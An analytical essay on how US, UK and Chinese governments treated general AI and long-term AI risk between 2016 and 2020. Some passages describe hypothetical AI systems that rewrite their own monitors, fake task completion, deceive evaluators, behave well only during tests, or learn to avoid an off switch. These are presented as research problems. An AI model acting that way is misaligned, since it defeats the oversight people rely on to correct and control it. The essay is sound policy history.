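The task force presented general AI as a goal, describing systems with the flexibility of human intelligence in learning, language, reasoning, creativity and planning. It thought building them would take a long, sustained research effort. It also saw the beginnings of a possible "third wave" of AI, after the hand-written rules of the 1980s and the machine learning of the 2000s. Systems in this wave would explain their results and carry their skills over to a broader range of tasks.

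The two documents of October 2016 differ slightly on timing. The White House report said that general AI was at least decades away and claimed a consensus of private-sector experts for this forecast. The National Science and Technology Council's task force wrote that there was "no general consensus", although most AI researchers believed that general AI was decades away. The task force's account fits the survey evidence better. It is also a weaker reason for setting the risk aside, because it allows that a minority expected general AI sooner.

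The task force discussed building general AI in one passage and long-term safety in another, without mentioning danger in the first or general AI in the second. It left readers to infer that the two might concern the same machines.

### Four lines of research on self-modifying AI

The chapter on safety begins with ordinary reasons why AI systems fail. Engineers cannot test every situation a system will encounter. A system that keeps learning after release may change in ways nobody predicted, and the goals programmers write down may differ from the ones they intended.

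On page 30, the task force added that AI systems may eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which the software substantially changes itself. This is the mechanism behind I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, though the task force did not discuss how fast or how far the process might go. It asked for research on four ways of keeping such systems safe.

Self-monitoring architectures would check whether a system still behaved as its designers intended. For example, if a program planned a firm's deliveries and improved its own code every night, a monitor could compare each new version with the original goal and detect if the program began marking parcels as delivered without sending them. The monitor would be hard to protect, because a program that can rewrite its planning code may also be able to rewrite the monitor's code.

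Confinement strategies would stop a system from escaping while people evaluated it. The simplest method is to run it on a computer with no network connection. But evaluators still have to read its output, and a capable system might persuade or deceive them. Confinement also ends when the evaluation does, so it gives no protection against a system that behaves well only during tests.

In value learning, a system infers what its users want, so programmers do not have to specify everything. A household robot might notice that its owner always steps around a vase and conclude that the vase should not be broken. But people's behaviour does not always reflect what they value. A robot that watched a smoker might conclude that the smoker wanted more cigarettes, when the smoker wanted to quit.

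The last item was value frameworks that are "provably resistant to self-modification". Researchers would look for a mathematical proof that a system's values stay intact when it rewrites itself. If a program must never disable its off switch, for example, the proof has to cover every later version of the program, including versions that no person has read. But if the system has learned the wrong values, locking them in will make the mistake permanent. Researchers would therefore need to ensure that the system keeps accepting correction, while leaving its other values open to change.

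The task force cited four papers in a footnote to the safety chapter: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the research agenda by Russell and colleagues, a paper by Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz on the rise of concerns over AI, and *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, whose names it garbled. So the drafters knew the literature on catastrophe, although they did not use the word in the chapter itself.

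The plan provided no money for the research proposed in the paragraph and did not require any agency to do it. The National Science and Technology Council put the government's unclassified spending on AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015, but that figure covers the whole field. The plan ends with two recommendations, to coordinate research between agencies and to study the supply of AI researchers.

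### The 2019 update

The Trump administration kept the 2016 plan, and in August 2018 it told the new Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a group of the government's most senior research officials, to update it. Officials asked the public for comments, and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, replied that the plan was "technically accurate". According to MeriTalk's *National AI R&D Plan Update Introduces New Focus on Public-Private Collabs* (2019), the officials who reviewed the plan decided to keep its original focus areas.

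The National Science and Technology Council updated its research plan in the *National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019). The privacy group EPIC noted in *White House Updates National AI Research and Development Plan* (2019) that the plan kept all seven original strategies and added an eighth, on partnerships with universities, industry and allies. Each chapter of the plan begins with new text, followed by most of the old text.

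| Subject | 2016 plan | 2019 update |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems "may eventually" become capable of it | Same sentence |
| Lines of safety research | Self-monitoring, confinement, value learning, resistant value frameworks | Same wording |
| Safety papers cited | Four, one with garbled authors' names | Same four, with the names corrected |
| Arrival of general AI | Most researchers think it "still decades away" | Same sentence |
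| General AI as a goal | A research topic in the chapter on long-term investment | Kept, and added to the chapter's opening argument for funding |
| Containment | Confinement of systems during evaluation | Kept, with a new call for containment methods that keep pace with AI |

The drafters did not cut or reword anything in the paragraph on long-term safety. This is mildly surprising, since the administration showed little interest in the subject elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of concern because they treated many other passages the same way. They also repeated the forecast that general AI was "decades" away. If that means at least twenty years, researchers expected general AI no earlier than 2036 when asked in 2016, and no earlier than 2039 by 2019. The drafters did not explain why the forecast stayed the same after three years of rapid progress.

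They expressed more concern about safety in the new text than in the old. They wrote that technical solutions to known safety and security problems "remain elusive", and that growing complexity would make it ever harder to verify that a system performs correctly. They wanted methods for the "creation, evaluation, deployment, and containment" of AI that would scale with its capability, and new ways to test "increasingly powerful systems". These words could apply to a system beyond human control, but most of the surrounding text is about people attacking AI systems.

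The programmes that the National Science and Technology Council listed under safety were just as practical, and none was for self-modifying systems. The Department of Transportation had issued guidance on automated vehicles. IARPA had announced two programmes to defend AI systems against attacks, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had announced a third. The Defense Department had promised to lead in "military ethics and AI safety".

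The goal of building general AI later drew criticism. When the White House asked for advice on another update, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology replied with *Recommendations to OSTP on the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. The paper recommended caution in long-term research that could produce "general purpose" or "human-like" AI.

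### What JASON told the Pentagon

In 2016 the Defense Department commissioned a study from JASON, a historically secretive group of scientists who advise the US government, and asked it directly about AGI. In their instructions, department officials wrote that existing robots worked well in tidy, narrow settings but badly in the open, uncertain ones that matter in war. They argued that to build machines that could cope, "we must develop the science base" for AGI.

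The officials had asked whether the breakthroughs needed for general intelligence had happened. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) answered, "Generally speaking, no." They had also asked whether machines could yet reason and plan in large, partly unknown settings. JASON pointed to self-driving cars, but did not count them as a step towards general intelligence. It advised the department to keep its AGI research "modest" and to put significant money into AI that assists people.

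JASON was blunter than the White House about catastrophic risk. It wrote that the claimed existential threats "seem at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. It argued that these fears came from predictions about AGI, a small research area with more publicity than results. The real advances were in deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, and JASON expected these advances to affect AGI "only modestly". It also warned against confusing two meanings of autonomy. An unmanned ship that follows complicated rules is autonomous in one sense, but it does not set its own goals, and JASON did not consider such weapons even a small step towards AGI.

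JASON's point about autonomy is good and applies to much of the public alarm about killer robots. Its claim about what most computer scientists thought is less well supported. JASON cited a panel of prominent AI researchers who looked ahead only to 2030 and found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent" threat. People can accept that a danger is not imminent without thinking that those who worry about it are uninformed. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, even the most-cited AI authors had put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8 percent on average.

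JASON also observed that the boundary between AI and "hoped-for AGI" keeps moving as AI succeeds. People had long thought that Go required something like general intelligence, and they stopped thinking so once a program won. If observers reclassify each success as narrow AI, they will see little progress towards AGI however fast the field is moving, so the absence of visible progress is less reassuring than it sounds.

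The Pentagon's last question, taken from the open letter of January 2015, was whether people could trust AI systems to perform correctly and verify that they would do what people wanted. JASON answered that methods for doing this were "immature". Deep neural networks failed in ways for which people had very little intuition, and engineers could not yet vouch for their reliability. JASON rejected the talk of existential threats but agreed with the letter's main technical concern. The press paid more attention to the rejection. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* presented an assessment of current research as a prediction.

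### The House hearing of June 2018

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, written for members of Congress in April 2018, also reported that experts generally agreed AGI was "many decades" away.

Two months later, on 26 June, two subcommittees of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology held a hearing partly about AGI. The transcript is titled *Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2018). The staff wrote that the hearing would cover the difference between narrow and general intelligence, research to advance AGI, and the technology's "game-changing potential and implications".

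Barbara Comstock, the Republican chair of the subcommittee, told members that AGI was decades away. She quoted Elon Musk on the risk to civilisation and asked whether people might one day lose control of their own machines. She called the idea far-fetched but acknowledged that scientists were discussing it, and said that her constituents worried more about privacy, cybersecurity and jobs. Daniel Lipinski, the senior Democrat, said that Congress would probably have to deal with the questions science fiction raised about intelligent robots, and that "we need to be ready".

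The committee had invited four witnesses. Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University missed the hearing because of a medical emergency, but his written statement went into the record. Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, appeared for the non-profit AI4ALL. The other two, Tim Persons and Greg Brockman, gave very different advice about how soon AGI might arrive.

Persons was chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. He told members that general AI was unlikely to be fully achieved "for decades if at all". In his written statement he was more cautious, attributing the forecast of decades to "some observers". The statement drew on a July 2017 forum of 21 experts. The risks he described were to jobs, privacy, civil liberties and economic inclusion, and he did not discuss loss of control.

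Brockman was a co-founder of OpenAI, then a non-profit, whose stated mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. He defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and argued that it might come sooner than people commonly expected. His argument had two parts:

1. A single technique, the artificial neural network, now worked for image recognition, speech, translation and complex games, and it improved as engineers ran it on more computing power.
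2. The computing power behind the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, for a total increase of 300,000 times.

The figures are consistent, since a 300,000-fold increase takes about eighteen doublings, or a little over five years at that rate. Brockman expected the trend to continue for another five years, which would multiply computing power again, by roughly 145,000. He compared the growth to a phone battery's life increasing from one day to 800 years, and then to 100 million years.

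None of this proves that AGI was near. More computing power might have stopped producing better results, or AGI might have needed a new idea. Brockman conceded that OpenAI did not know, and concluded only that, with progress so rapid, it was unwise to be too confident in either direction. He also had an interest in the answer, since OpenAI existed to work on AGI. Still, he gave the committee a trend it could check, whereas Persons gave it a summary of opinion. One of Brockman's examples was a neural network that had learned from 7,000 books, the first in the series of GPT models that later powered ChatGPT.

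Brockman saw the core danger of AGI as its potential to cause rapid change. He warned that machines might pursue goals their operators had specified wrongly, malicious people might take over systems already in use, or an economy might grow out of control without improving human lives. He did not mention extinction. He showed members OpenAI's charter, which committed the organization to leaving time for safety and refusing a race to build AGI first. He mainly asked policymakers to start measuring AI progress so that they could plan with "forecasts rather than intuition".

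The committee's chairman, Lamar Smith, announced that members would consider two bills the next day. One would set up a national programme of quantum research, and the other would renew the National Institute of Standards and Technology and direct it to keep supporting AI and data science. Comstock had also co-sponsored a bill on preparing workers for AI. In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which published its final report in 2021. Congress's National AI Initiative Act of 2020 dealt with coordinating federal AI work.

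### The Trump administration's own statements

Two of the administration's accounts of its AI policy do not mention AGI, loss of control or catastrophe. One is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018), a three-page account of a meeting of senior research officials that November. The officials discussed research, data, computing and worker training, and their joint statement was about keeping American leadership in AI.

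The White House's web page on AI research, which officials updated until January 2021, describes a commitment to double non-defence spending on AI research over two years and $140 million in awards for seven research institutes. It lists no programme for long-term safety.

The executive order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, issued in February 2019, launched what NITRD's page on *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) describes as a concerted effort to promote and protect American AI. The order directed agencies to make AI a research priority, share their data and computing power, and help develop technical standards. It also called for public trust in AI and for the protection of civil liberties and privacy.

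Some government-funded researchers defined their subject to exclude AGI. A study by MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019), which does research for the Defense Department, gave its scope as "Narrow AI not General AI". This is a reasonable limit for a laboratory with a practical job to do, but it means the study has no bearing on whether general AI is possible or dangerous.

### What became of the milestone monitoring

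In October 2016 the White House recommended that its AI subcommittee monitor milestones on the way to general AI. The National Science and Technology Council had already chartered the subcommittee that May partly "to monitor the development of AI technologies".

Under President Trump, the subcommittee's published work shifted to updating the research plan and tracking agencies' progress on it. The Select Committee gave it guidance on both tasks in November 2018. This tracking shows whether agencies are doing the research they promised, but reveals little about how close anyone is to general AI. From September 2019, agencies also reported their non-defence AI spending under the plan's headings. The White House called this a way of tracking "America's prioritization" of AI research, and described the subcommittee as the Select Committee's operations and implementation arm. Neither the White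 House page nor the Select Committee's update mentions the milestones.

A subcommittee updating its list would have had good reason to discuss two developments. One of the signs that researchers had suggested in 2016 was a single method replacing several, and Brockman described almost exactly that to Congress less than two years later. Another was transfer learning. JASON had already told the Pentagon that it could take a neural network trained on public images and retrain only the top few layers to recognise military ones. Neither development amounted to general AI, and moving from one set of images to another is a small step.

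Officials may have monitored AI progress in private, because the White House had promised public reports only "when appropriate". Public reporting most likely lapsed. Twenty months after the White House recommended the monitoring, Brockman urged policymakers to do much the same thing and start measuring progress in AI. A year after he spoke, the National Science and Technology Council was still describing AlphaGo as a system that would need "significant re-engineering" before it could do anything else.

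## The House of Lords report and British policy, 2016–2020

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee questioned scientists about AGI two years before the House hearing in Washington. It published its report on 12 October 2016, the same day the White House published its own. The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, followed with a much longer report in April 2018.

### What MPs heard in 2016

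The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began its inquiry in March 2016, after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee collected 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses, according to its report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016).

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records the first hearing, on 24 May. Nicola Blackwood, the chair, opened with Elon Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" and asked how far AI had really come. Nick Jennings, who spoke for the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, replied that narrow AI was already in everyday use but that general AI was "an extremely long way away". He still wanted public discussion to start at once, because he thought the government had consulted people too late about genetically modified crops.

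Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, told the MPs that across several surveys the average expert expected an even chance of human-level AI by some year between 2040 and 2050. He said there might be a 10 percent chance of it within the 2020s. He conceded that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but thought they knew the technology better than outsiders did. These figures are hard to reconcile with Jennings's answer, since a one-in-ten chance within fourteen years is not extremely remote.

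Cotton-Barratt thought it was too early to settle the long-term questions and told the MPs not to try, but he asked them to write rules that would still work if AI became far more capable. For example, a rule that a doctor must check every diagnosis a machine makes is useful while the doctor can judge the diagnosis. If the machine becomes much better than any doctor, the check may become a formality.

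He also explained why research on controlling such systems should start early. He would wait with most technologies, because engineers learn more from existing machines than imagined ones, but he made an exception for AI because its effects might be so extreme. When asked how to align a machine's values with human ones, he said researchers were still drawing up agendas.

Another exchange shows how easily people confused two meanings of control. Jim Dowd, a Labour MP, asked whether the public feared that people were creating something they might be unable to control. Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, replied that driverless cars in California had fewer accidents than ordinary ones, and that proper testing and regulation should put such fears to rest. A low accident rate is good evidence that a car drives well, but we can infer little from it about whether a much more capable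 machine would let people switch it off.

The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, sent the committee a proposal for a permanent body under the government's chief scientific adviser to monitor the long-term future of AI. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that nobody knew how long the path to high-level machine intelligence was, but that people would keep taking steps along it because each would be worth a great deal to companies and security services. He wanted a permanent body because he thought no single moment would be right for a decisive intervention. He wanted it to focus "explicitly on long-term issues", since he expected short-term concerns to push them aside otherwise.

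### What the MPs concluded

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote that general AI did not yet exist, and that people still disagreed about whether it was possible and when it might arrive. It then quoted the 2014 article in which Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". The MPs did not say whether they agreed, and their passage on general AI left out Cotton-Barratt's dates.

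The MPs came closest to discussing loss of control when they considered how to verify that AI works as intended. They mentioned reports that DeepMind and Oxford academics were developing a "kill switch" that would let people interrupt a system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid the interruptions. For example, staff might stop a warehouse robot whenever it comes too close to them. If the robot earns a reward for each box it moves, it might learn to stay out of reach of the switch, because each stop reduces its reward. The MPs presented this research as progress in software testing and did not connect it to Hawking's warning.

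The MPs' main proposal was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. Price had asked for a standing body, and four organisations concerned with long-term risk had jointly asked for a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on fertility treatment in the 1980s. The MPs gave the commission a broad remit covering the social, ethical and legal implications of "recent and potential developments", but left out the explicit long-term focus that Price had thought essential.

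One surprisingly strong phrase in the recommendation is only slight evidence that the MPs were thinking of AGI. The commission was to advise the government on any regulation required "on limits to its progression", meaning the progression of AI. Read literally, this would allow the commission to recommend holding AI back. But the MPs did not explain what limits they meant, and the issues they listed just before were verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety. They also thought it too soon for sector-wide regulation.

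The committee cited the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which both studied human extinction, as examples of Britain's "intellectual leadership" on governing AI. On publication day, however, its interim chair, Tania Mathias, told the press that AI had some way to go before it resembled *Star Wars* and that current machines had "narrow and specific roles", according to WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016).

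The government's reply appeared on 16 January 2017 in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2017). Three days later, the co-chairs of a Royal Society and British Academy project on data governance welcomed the government's "signal that it will draw on expertise" in choosing principles and regulation (British Academy, 2017). Ministers never set up the commission at the Turing Institute. A year after the reply, the prime minister, Theresa May, confirmed plans for a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which The People Space described as an advisory body on "ethical, safe and innovative uses of data, including AI".

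### Whom the Lords consulted

The Lords appointed a thirteen-member Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired it, and its members included the sociologist Anthony Giddens and the Bishop of Oxford. Its task was to consider the "economic, ethical and social implications" of advances in AI.

The Lords committee issued its call for evidence on 19 July 2017. That evening, two all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs), which are informal gatherings of MPs and peers, held a joint meeting on how to make AI safe for humans. The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* lists Nick Bostrom and Ed Felten among the participants, with the astronomer Martin Rees in the chair. MPs and peers who attended could hear the argument about superintelligence from Bostrom, its best-known advocate, and from Felten, a former White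 House official who doubted parts of it.

*AI in the UK* (2018), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, drew on much more evidence than the Commons inquiry. The peers received 223 written submissions and questioned 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December. They visited DeepMind, the BBC and a technology trade association. A data science company taught them to program a neural network, and the National Cyber Security Centre briefed them in private. In Cambridge they met researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, who study the opportunities and risks of AI over the coming decades.

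The Leverhulme Centre also sent written evidence, mostly by its director, Stephen Cave. Simon Beard of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk sent a separate submission, with help from five colleagues there and at other institutions. Beard began with the benefits of AI, which suggests that researchers who study human extinction did not want the peers to think they opposed the technology.

The committee used this community's work, at least on other subjects. Its report opens with an imagined day in the near future, in which someone receives an email that perfectly imitates their partner's writing and asks for their bank login. A footnote cites *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report from the two existential-risk institutes, OpenAI and others, in support of the scene. The peers were also convinced by Luke Muehlhauser's argument that popular histories exaggerate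 how wildly early AI researchers had promised success. Muehlhauser was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which funded work on the dangers of advanced AI. His argument is relevant to AGI because a long record of broken promises is one of the usual reasons for doubting forecasts of it.

### Paragraphs 14 to 16

The committee adopted the government's definition of AI from its November 2017 industrial strategy, which covers technologies that can perform tasks "that would otherwise require human intelligence", such as recognising speech or translating. The peers added that current systems can usually learn or adapt. Neither version excludes AGI, which would perform many more such tasks. The report excludes it a page later, in three short paragraphs.

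Paragraph 14 describes AGI as a machine able to think, or to convincingly simulate "all of the intellectual capacities of a human being", and potentially to surpass them. The mention of simulation is helpful because it sets aside whether a machine can be conscious. The peers then call such a machine "intellectually indistinguishable" from a person, which doesn't quite fit with surpassing one. Paragraph 15 defines narrow systems in the usual way.

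In paragraph 16 of its report, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence stated that "artificial intelligence" would mean narrow AI unless it explicitly said otherwise. To justify this definition, which excluded AGI, the committee wrote that narrow systems had made the recent progress and were likely to have the greatest impact on people's lives, whereas there had been "little to no progress" in developing AGI. For the lack of progress, it cited only the written evidence of Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford.

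Wooldridge was well qualified to judge, and many of his colleagues would have agreed. No system in April 2018 could do a person's full range of intellectual work, or anything close to it. But the peers inferred too much from this. The lack of visible progress showed that AGI was not imminent, but it was poor evidence about the next thirty years, especially in a field where single discoveries had recently changed what was possible. JASON had warned a year earlier that people tend to reclassify each success as narrow AI.

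There was also some evidence of progress towards AGI. In December 2017, the month the committee finished taking oral evidence, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a single learning method that mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game of shogi without human examples. AlphaZero was still narrow, because engineers had to train a separate network for each game. But researchers had told the White House that one method replacing several would be among the signs of approaching AGI. Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a similar case to Congress two months after the Lords reported. On this evidence, it was defensible in 2018 to say that there had been "little progress", but less so to say "little to no progress".

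The claim about impact lacks a necessary timeframe. Narrow AI was almost certain to matter more than AGI over the next five years. Over a lifetime, the claim is true only if AGI doesn't arrive or matters little. The survey dates that Cotton-Barratt had given MPs implied an even chance of human-level AI by the time someone aged 30 in 2018 was between 52 and 62.

### "Far more mundane, yet still pressing"

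In the more forthright summary, the peers wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". They had discussed a world without work and superintelligent machines, but they believed that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". In 2016, MPs had quoted Hawking's warning and left the matter open. Eighteen months later, after a period of rapid advances, the peers explicitly discounted the more extreme scenarios.

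The Lords gave less support for their judgement than the White House had given for a similar one in 2016, which it backed with a rough forecast, an argument about policy and a request for longer-term research. In the summary of their report, the Lords give no date or probability for superintelligence and do not ask for research on controlling it. They do ask for investment in neglected areas of AI, to sustain innovation, and for researchers to consider how others might misuse their work.

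The word "real" is ambiguous. The peers may have meant that superintelligence would probably never exist, or that it was too far off to merit as much of ministers' attention as biased software and lost jobs. The first claim would need strong evidence about the limits of what machines can do, while the second is a judgment about priorities that a committee with nine months and a broad remit was entitled to make.

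Price had warned MPs against this kind of prioritising, asking them not to put the subject off for another decade or generation because it seemed too hard, too much like science fiction, or less pressing than other AI issues. His objection applies to the second claim, since everyday problems will always be more pressing than a distant one until the distant one is close. The peers could reply that a government with little expertise in AI would learn most from problems it could already observe. That would be a good answer if someone else were responsible for monitoring the distant ones.

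This approach was natural for the Lords because they saw AI as similar to electricity, which began with a few niche uses and became part of almost everything, bringing economic growth, deaths by electrocution, and arguments over ownership and control. The comparison is good for thinking about jobs, monopolies and safety standards, but less useful for loss of control, because electricity does not pursue goals or have any reason to stop people from switching it off.

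### The power to "hurt, destroy or deceive"

Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford on Developing Artificial Intelligence in the UK* (2018) reports that the members drew up five principles towards the end of the inquiry. Four concern the common good, fairness and intelligibility, privacy, and education. The fifth, as The People Space reproduced it, is that people should never give AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

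The committee's chapter on risks suggests that the fifth principle has a more ordinary purpose than stopping the machines in Bostrom's book, although out of context it sounds like a rule against them. The chapter covers legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons. "Hurt" and "destroy" fit the weapons, and "deceive" fits the fake emails and videos in the imagined day. In the same day, a bank customer is a little unnerved that an employee called Sarah turns out to be software, but doesn't mind much. On a strict reading of the fifth principle, the bank should not have let her pass for a person.

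The verb "vest" also limits how far the principle applies to superintelligence. People vest a power when they choose to hand it over, as when an army lets a drone pick its own targets. In the loss-of-control scenario, the system acquires the power to do harm during some harmless task, without anyone handing it over. A developer could therefore follow the principle and still build such a system. The principle would help only if developers read it as requiring them to prove in advance that a system could not gain such power, but the committee offered it as the basis for a voluntary code.

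Even for weapons, much depends on the meaning of "autonomous". The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recorded a range of cases that Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons, had described to MPs in 2016. In one, a commander picks a particular object and the weapon strikes it. In another, the commander picks a type of object within a small area. In a third, the weapon roams over a large area for a long time, looking for many types of target. A person starts the attack in all three cases, but in the third that person cannot predict where the weapon will strike.

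The Ministry of Defence called a system autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The peers objected that this definition differed from those used by most other governments. The test is so demanding that Moyes's roaming weapon might well fail it and count as automated instead. Under the ministry's definition, a promise never to use autonomous weapons would cover machines with something like human understanding, but few weapons that an army could buy. The committee wanted a panel of military and AI experts to agree new wording within eight months. The ministry replied that it had "no plans to change the definition".

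### What ministers wrote

The government's first AI documents were about economic growth. *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK*, an independent review by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti, appeared in October 2017. The industrial strategy of November 2017 made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges". In April 2018, ten days after the Lords reported, the government and industry agreed the AI Sector Deal, a package worth up to £950 million that covered funding, skills, infrastructure and the adoption of AI. About £600 million of it was new money.

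In June, the UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) answered the Lords' recommendations in order. The replies on liability, misuse, weapons, regulation and ethics do not mention AGI, superintelligence or extinction, but the recommendations on those subjects didn't either. In their covering letter, the two ministers responsible, Gyimah and James (2018), did not mention long-term risk and wrote that they were "reassured" that the committee's findings matched the government's work.

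Ministers agreed with the peers that "blanket AI-specific regulation" would be inappropriate at that stage. They announced a ministerial working group to look ahead for gaps where rules needed to adapt to technologies such as AI, and a £10 million fund to help regulators experiment. With that remit, the group would have noticed AGI only if it first created a problem for an existing regulator.

The House of Lords committee and the UK Government disagreed about AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain. The committee held that no one should deploy AI with a substantial effect on a person's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It accepted that this might delay the deployment of deep neural networks. The Government answered that too much emphasis on transparency could deter development, and that transparency was sometimes prohibitively difficult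 to achieve with deep learning. The health department worried that patients would lose access to useful diagnostic tools.

This dispute is a practical test of the White House's 2016 argument that good policy would be almost the same whether or not superintelligence was dangerous. That argument depends on measures like a duty to explain decisions, which helps patients today and might later help people keep control of a far more capable system. But suppose the duty costs £100 million a year in delayed treatments and prevents £80 million of harm from bad decisions. A government that counted only these present effects would reject it. If the duty also had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of preventing a £50 billion disaster, its expected benefit would rise by £50 million a year, and the government should accept it. Ignoring the long-term risk can therefore change near-term policy, even when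 a measure looks useful on both views.

Another of the peers' proposals was relevant to catastrophic risk, although they did not present it that way. They wanted the government to hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree a common framework for developing AI ethically. Ministers replied with a list of new institutions and the terms of the Sector Deal, but did not say whether they would hold the summit. Britain hosted its first global summit on AI, which focused on safety, in November 2023, almost four years after the peers' deadline.

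### The debate of November 2018 and the follow-up

The Lords debated their committee's report on 19 November 2018. Clement-Jones gives the fullest account in the official record, Hansard (2018), of why the committee treated superintelligence as it did. He told the House that it had worked against a background of "lurid forecasts of doom and destruction" in the media and some blind optimism. He said its members were "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk", but were not blind optimists either. The evidence had persuaded them that people could avoid the risks of widespread AI or reduce their impact.

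This is a reasonable description of bias, fraud and job losses but an incomplete answer to Musk, because most people who worried about superintelligence also thought the danger was avoidable. Bostrom and Russell wanted research because they expected it to help. They disagreed with the committee about whether work on the problem needed to start soon, which Clement-Jones did not discuss in his speech. He relied on the five principles to reduce the risks, and on existing regulators to make sure companies behaved ethically.

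He gave the government a "mixed scorecard". He welcomed the new ethics centre but considered the Sector Deal only a start, and he called the Ministry of Defence's definition of autonomous weapons "deeply worrying". The next two speakers, Chris Holmes and Clive Hollick, had also sat on the committee. Holmes, a Conservative, talked about data, talent, regional clusters and public engagement. Hollick, from Labour, was mainly concerned with work, and quoted predictions that AI would eliminate between 10 and nearly 40 percent of current jobs. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018), the minister who replied hoped that the government had made more progress since June and pointed to its choice of a chair for the AI Council, a new advisory body.

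Select committees of this kind close once they have reported, so another Lords body, the Liaison Committee, checked on progress and wrote to ministers in January 2020. The UK Government (2020) replied on 14 August, apologising for the delay in "extraordinary times", the first months of the pandemic, and describing its continuing commitment to the Grand Challenge on AI and data.

The Liaison Committee published *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* that December. The law firm Wiggin summarised the report's main conclusions in *Government publishes response to House of Lords Liaison Committee Report*. The committee wanted better coordination of AI policy across national and local government. It saw a clear consensus that ethical AI was the only sustainable way forward, and thought the government should move from deciding what the ethics were to applying them.

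The case for revisiting paragraph 16 had grown stronger by then. In the summer of 2020 OpenAI had released GPT-3, a single language model that could translate, summarise, answer questions and write simple computer code without separate training for each task. It made many mistakes and was a long way from AGI, but the narrow systems in the peers' report could not move between tasks in this way. The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published in February 2021, promised to take seriously the message that there was no room for complacency. Seven months later, ministers published a national AI strategy that promised to take the long-term risk from AGI seriously too.

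## China, Russia and other strategies outside Europe and the United States, 2016–2020

Chinese and Russian officials listed general AI among the research for scientists to pursue, but wrote much less about what might happen if that research succeeded. They could see no more progress towards general AI than the House of Lords committee, which set AGI aside in 2018 because it saw almost none.

### One phrase in China's 2017 plan

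The State Council, China's cabinet, completed the *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), or *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, on 8 July and published it on 20 July. It instructed every province and ministry to carry out the plan, which therefore had far more authority than a parliamentary report. Under the plan, China was to match the world's advanced level in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

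The Chinese term for general AI, 通用人工智能, occurs once in the plan, in a box on basic theory that lists eight areas of research. The first area, on big data, has five topics, the last of which is data-driven mathematical models and theory for general AI. The State Council did not explain what such a model would do.

English readers could easily miss this because DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), a widely used English version, renders the phrase without the words "general AI". The Foundation for Law and International Affairs' translation of the State Council's plan, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), keeps those words but loses other things.

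| Chinese | Close rendering | DigiChina | Foundation for Law and International Affairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 通用人工智能数学模型 | mathematical models of general AI | "common AI data models" | "general artificial intelligence mathematical model" |
| 接近或超过人类智能水平 | approaching or exceeding the level of human intelligence | "approach or exceed human intelligence levels" | "close to or more than human intelligence level" |
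| 超人感知 | superhuman perception | "superhuman sensing" | "superman perception" |
| 强泛化能力 | strong ability to generalise | "strong generalization capabilities" | "strong ability" |

The Chinese text of the State Council's plan does not mention strong AI, superintelligence or human extinction. The characters for "strong AI" (强人工智能) appear many times, but always within a longer phrase such as "strengthen AI" (加强人工智能). The characters for "superintelligence" (超级智能) appear once, in a phrase about powerful computing facilities. The only disasters in the plan are natural ones, such as earthquakes and floods, which AI would help to monitor.

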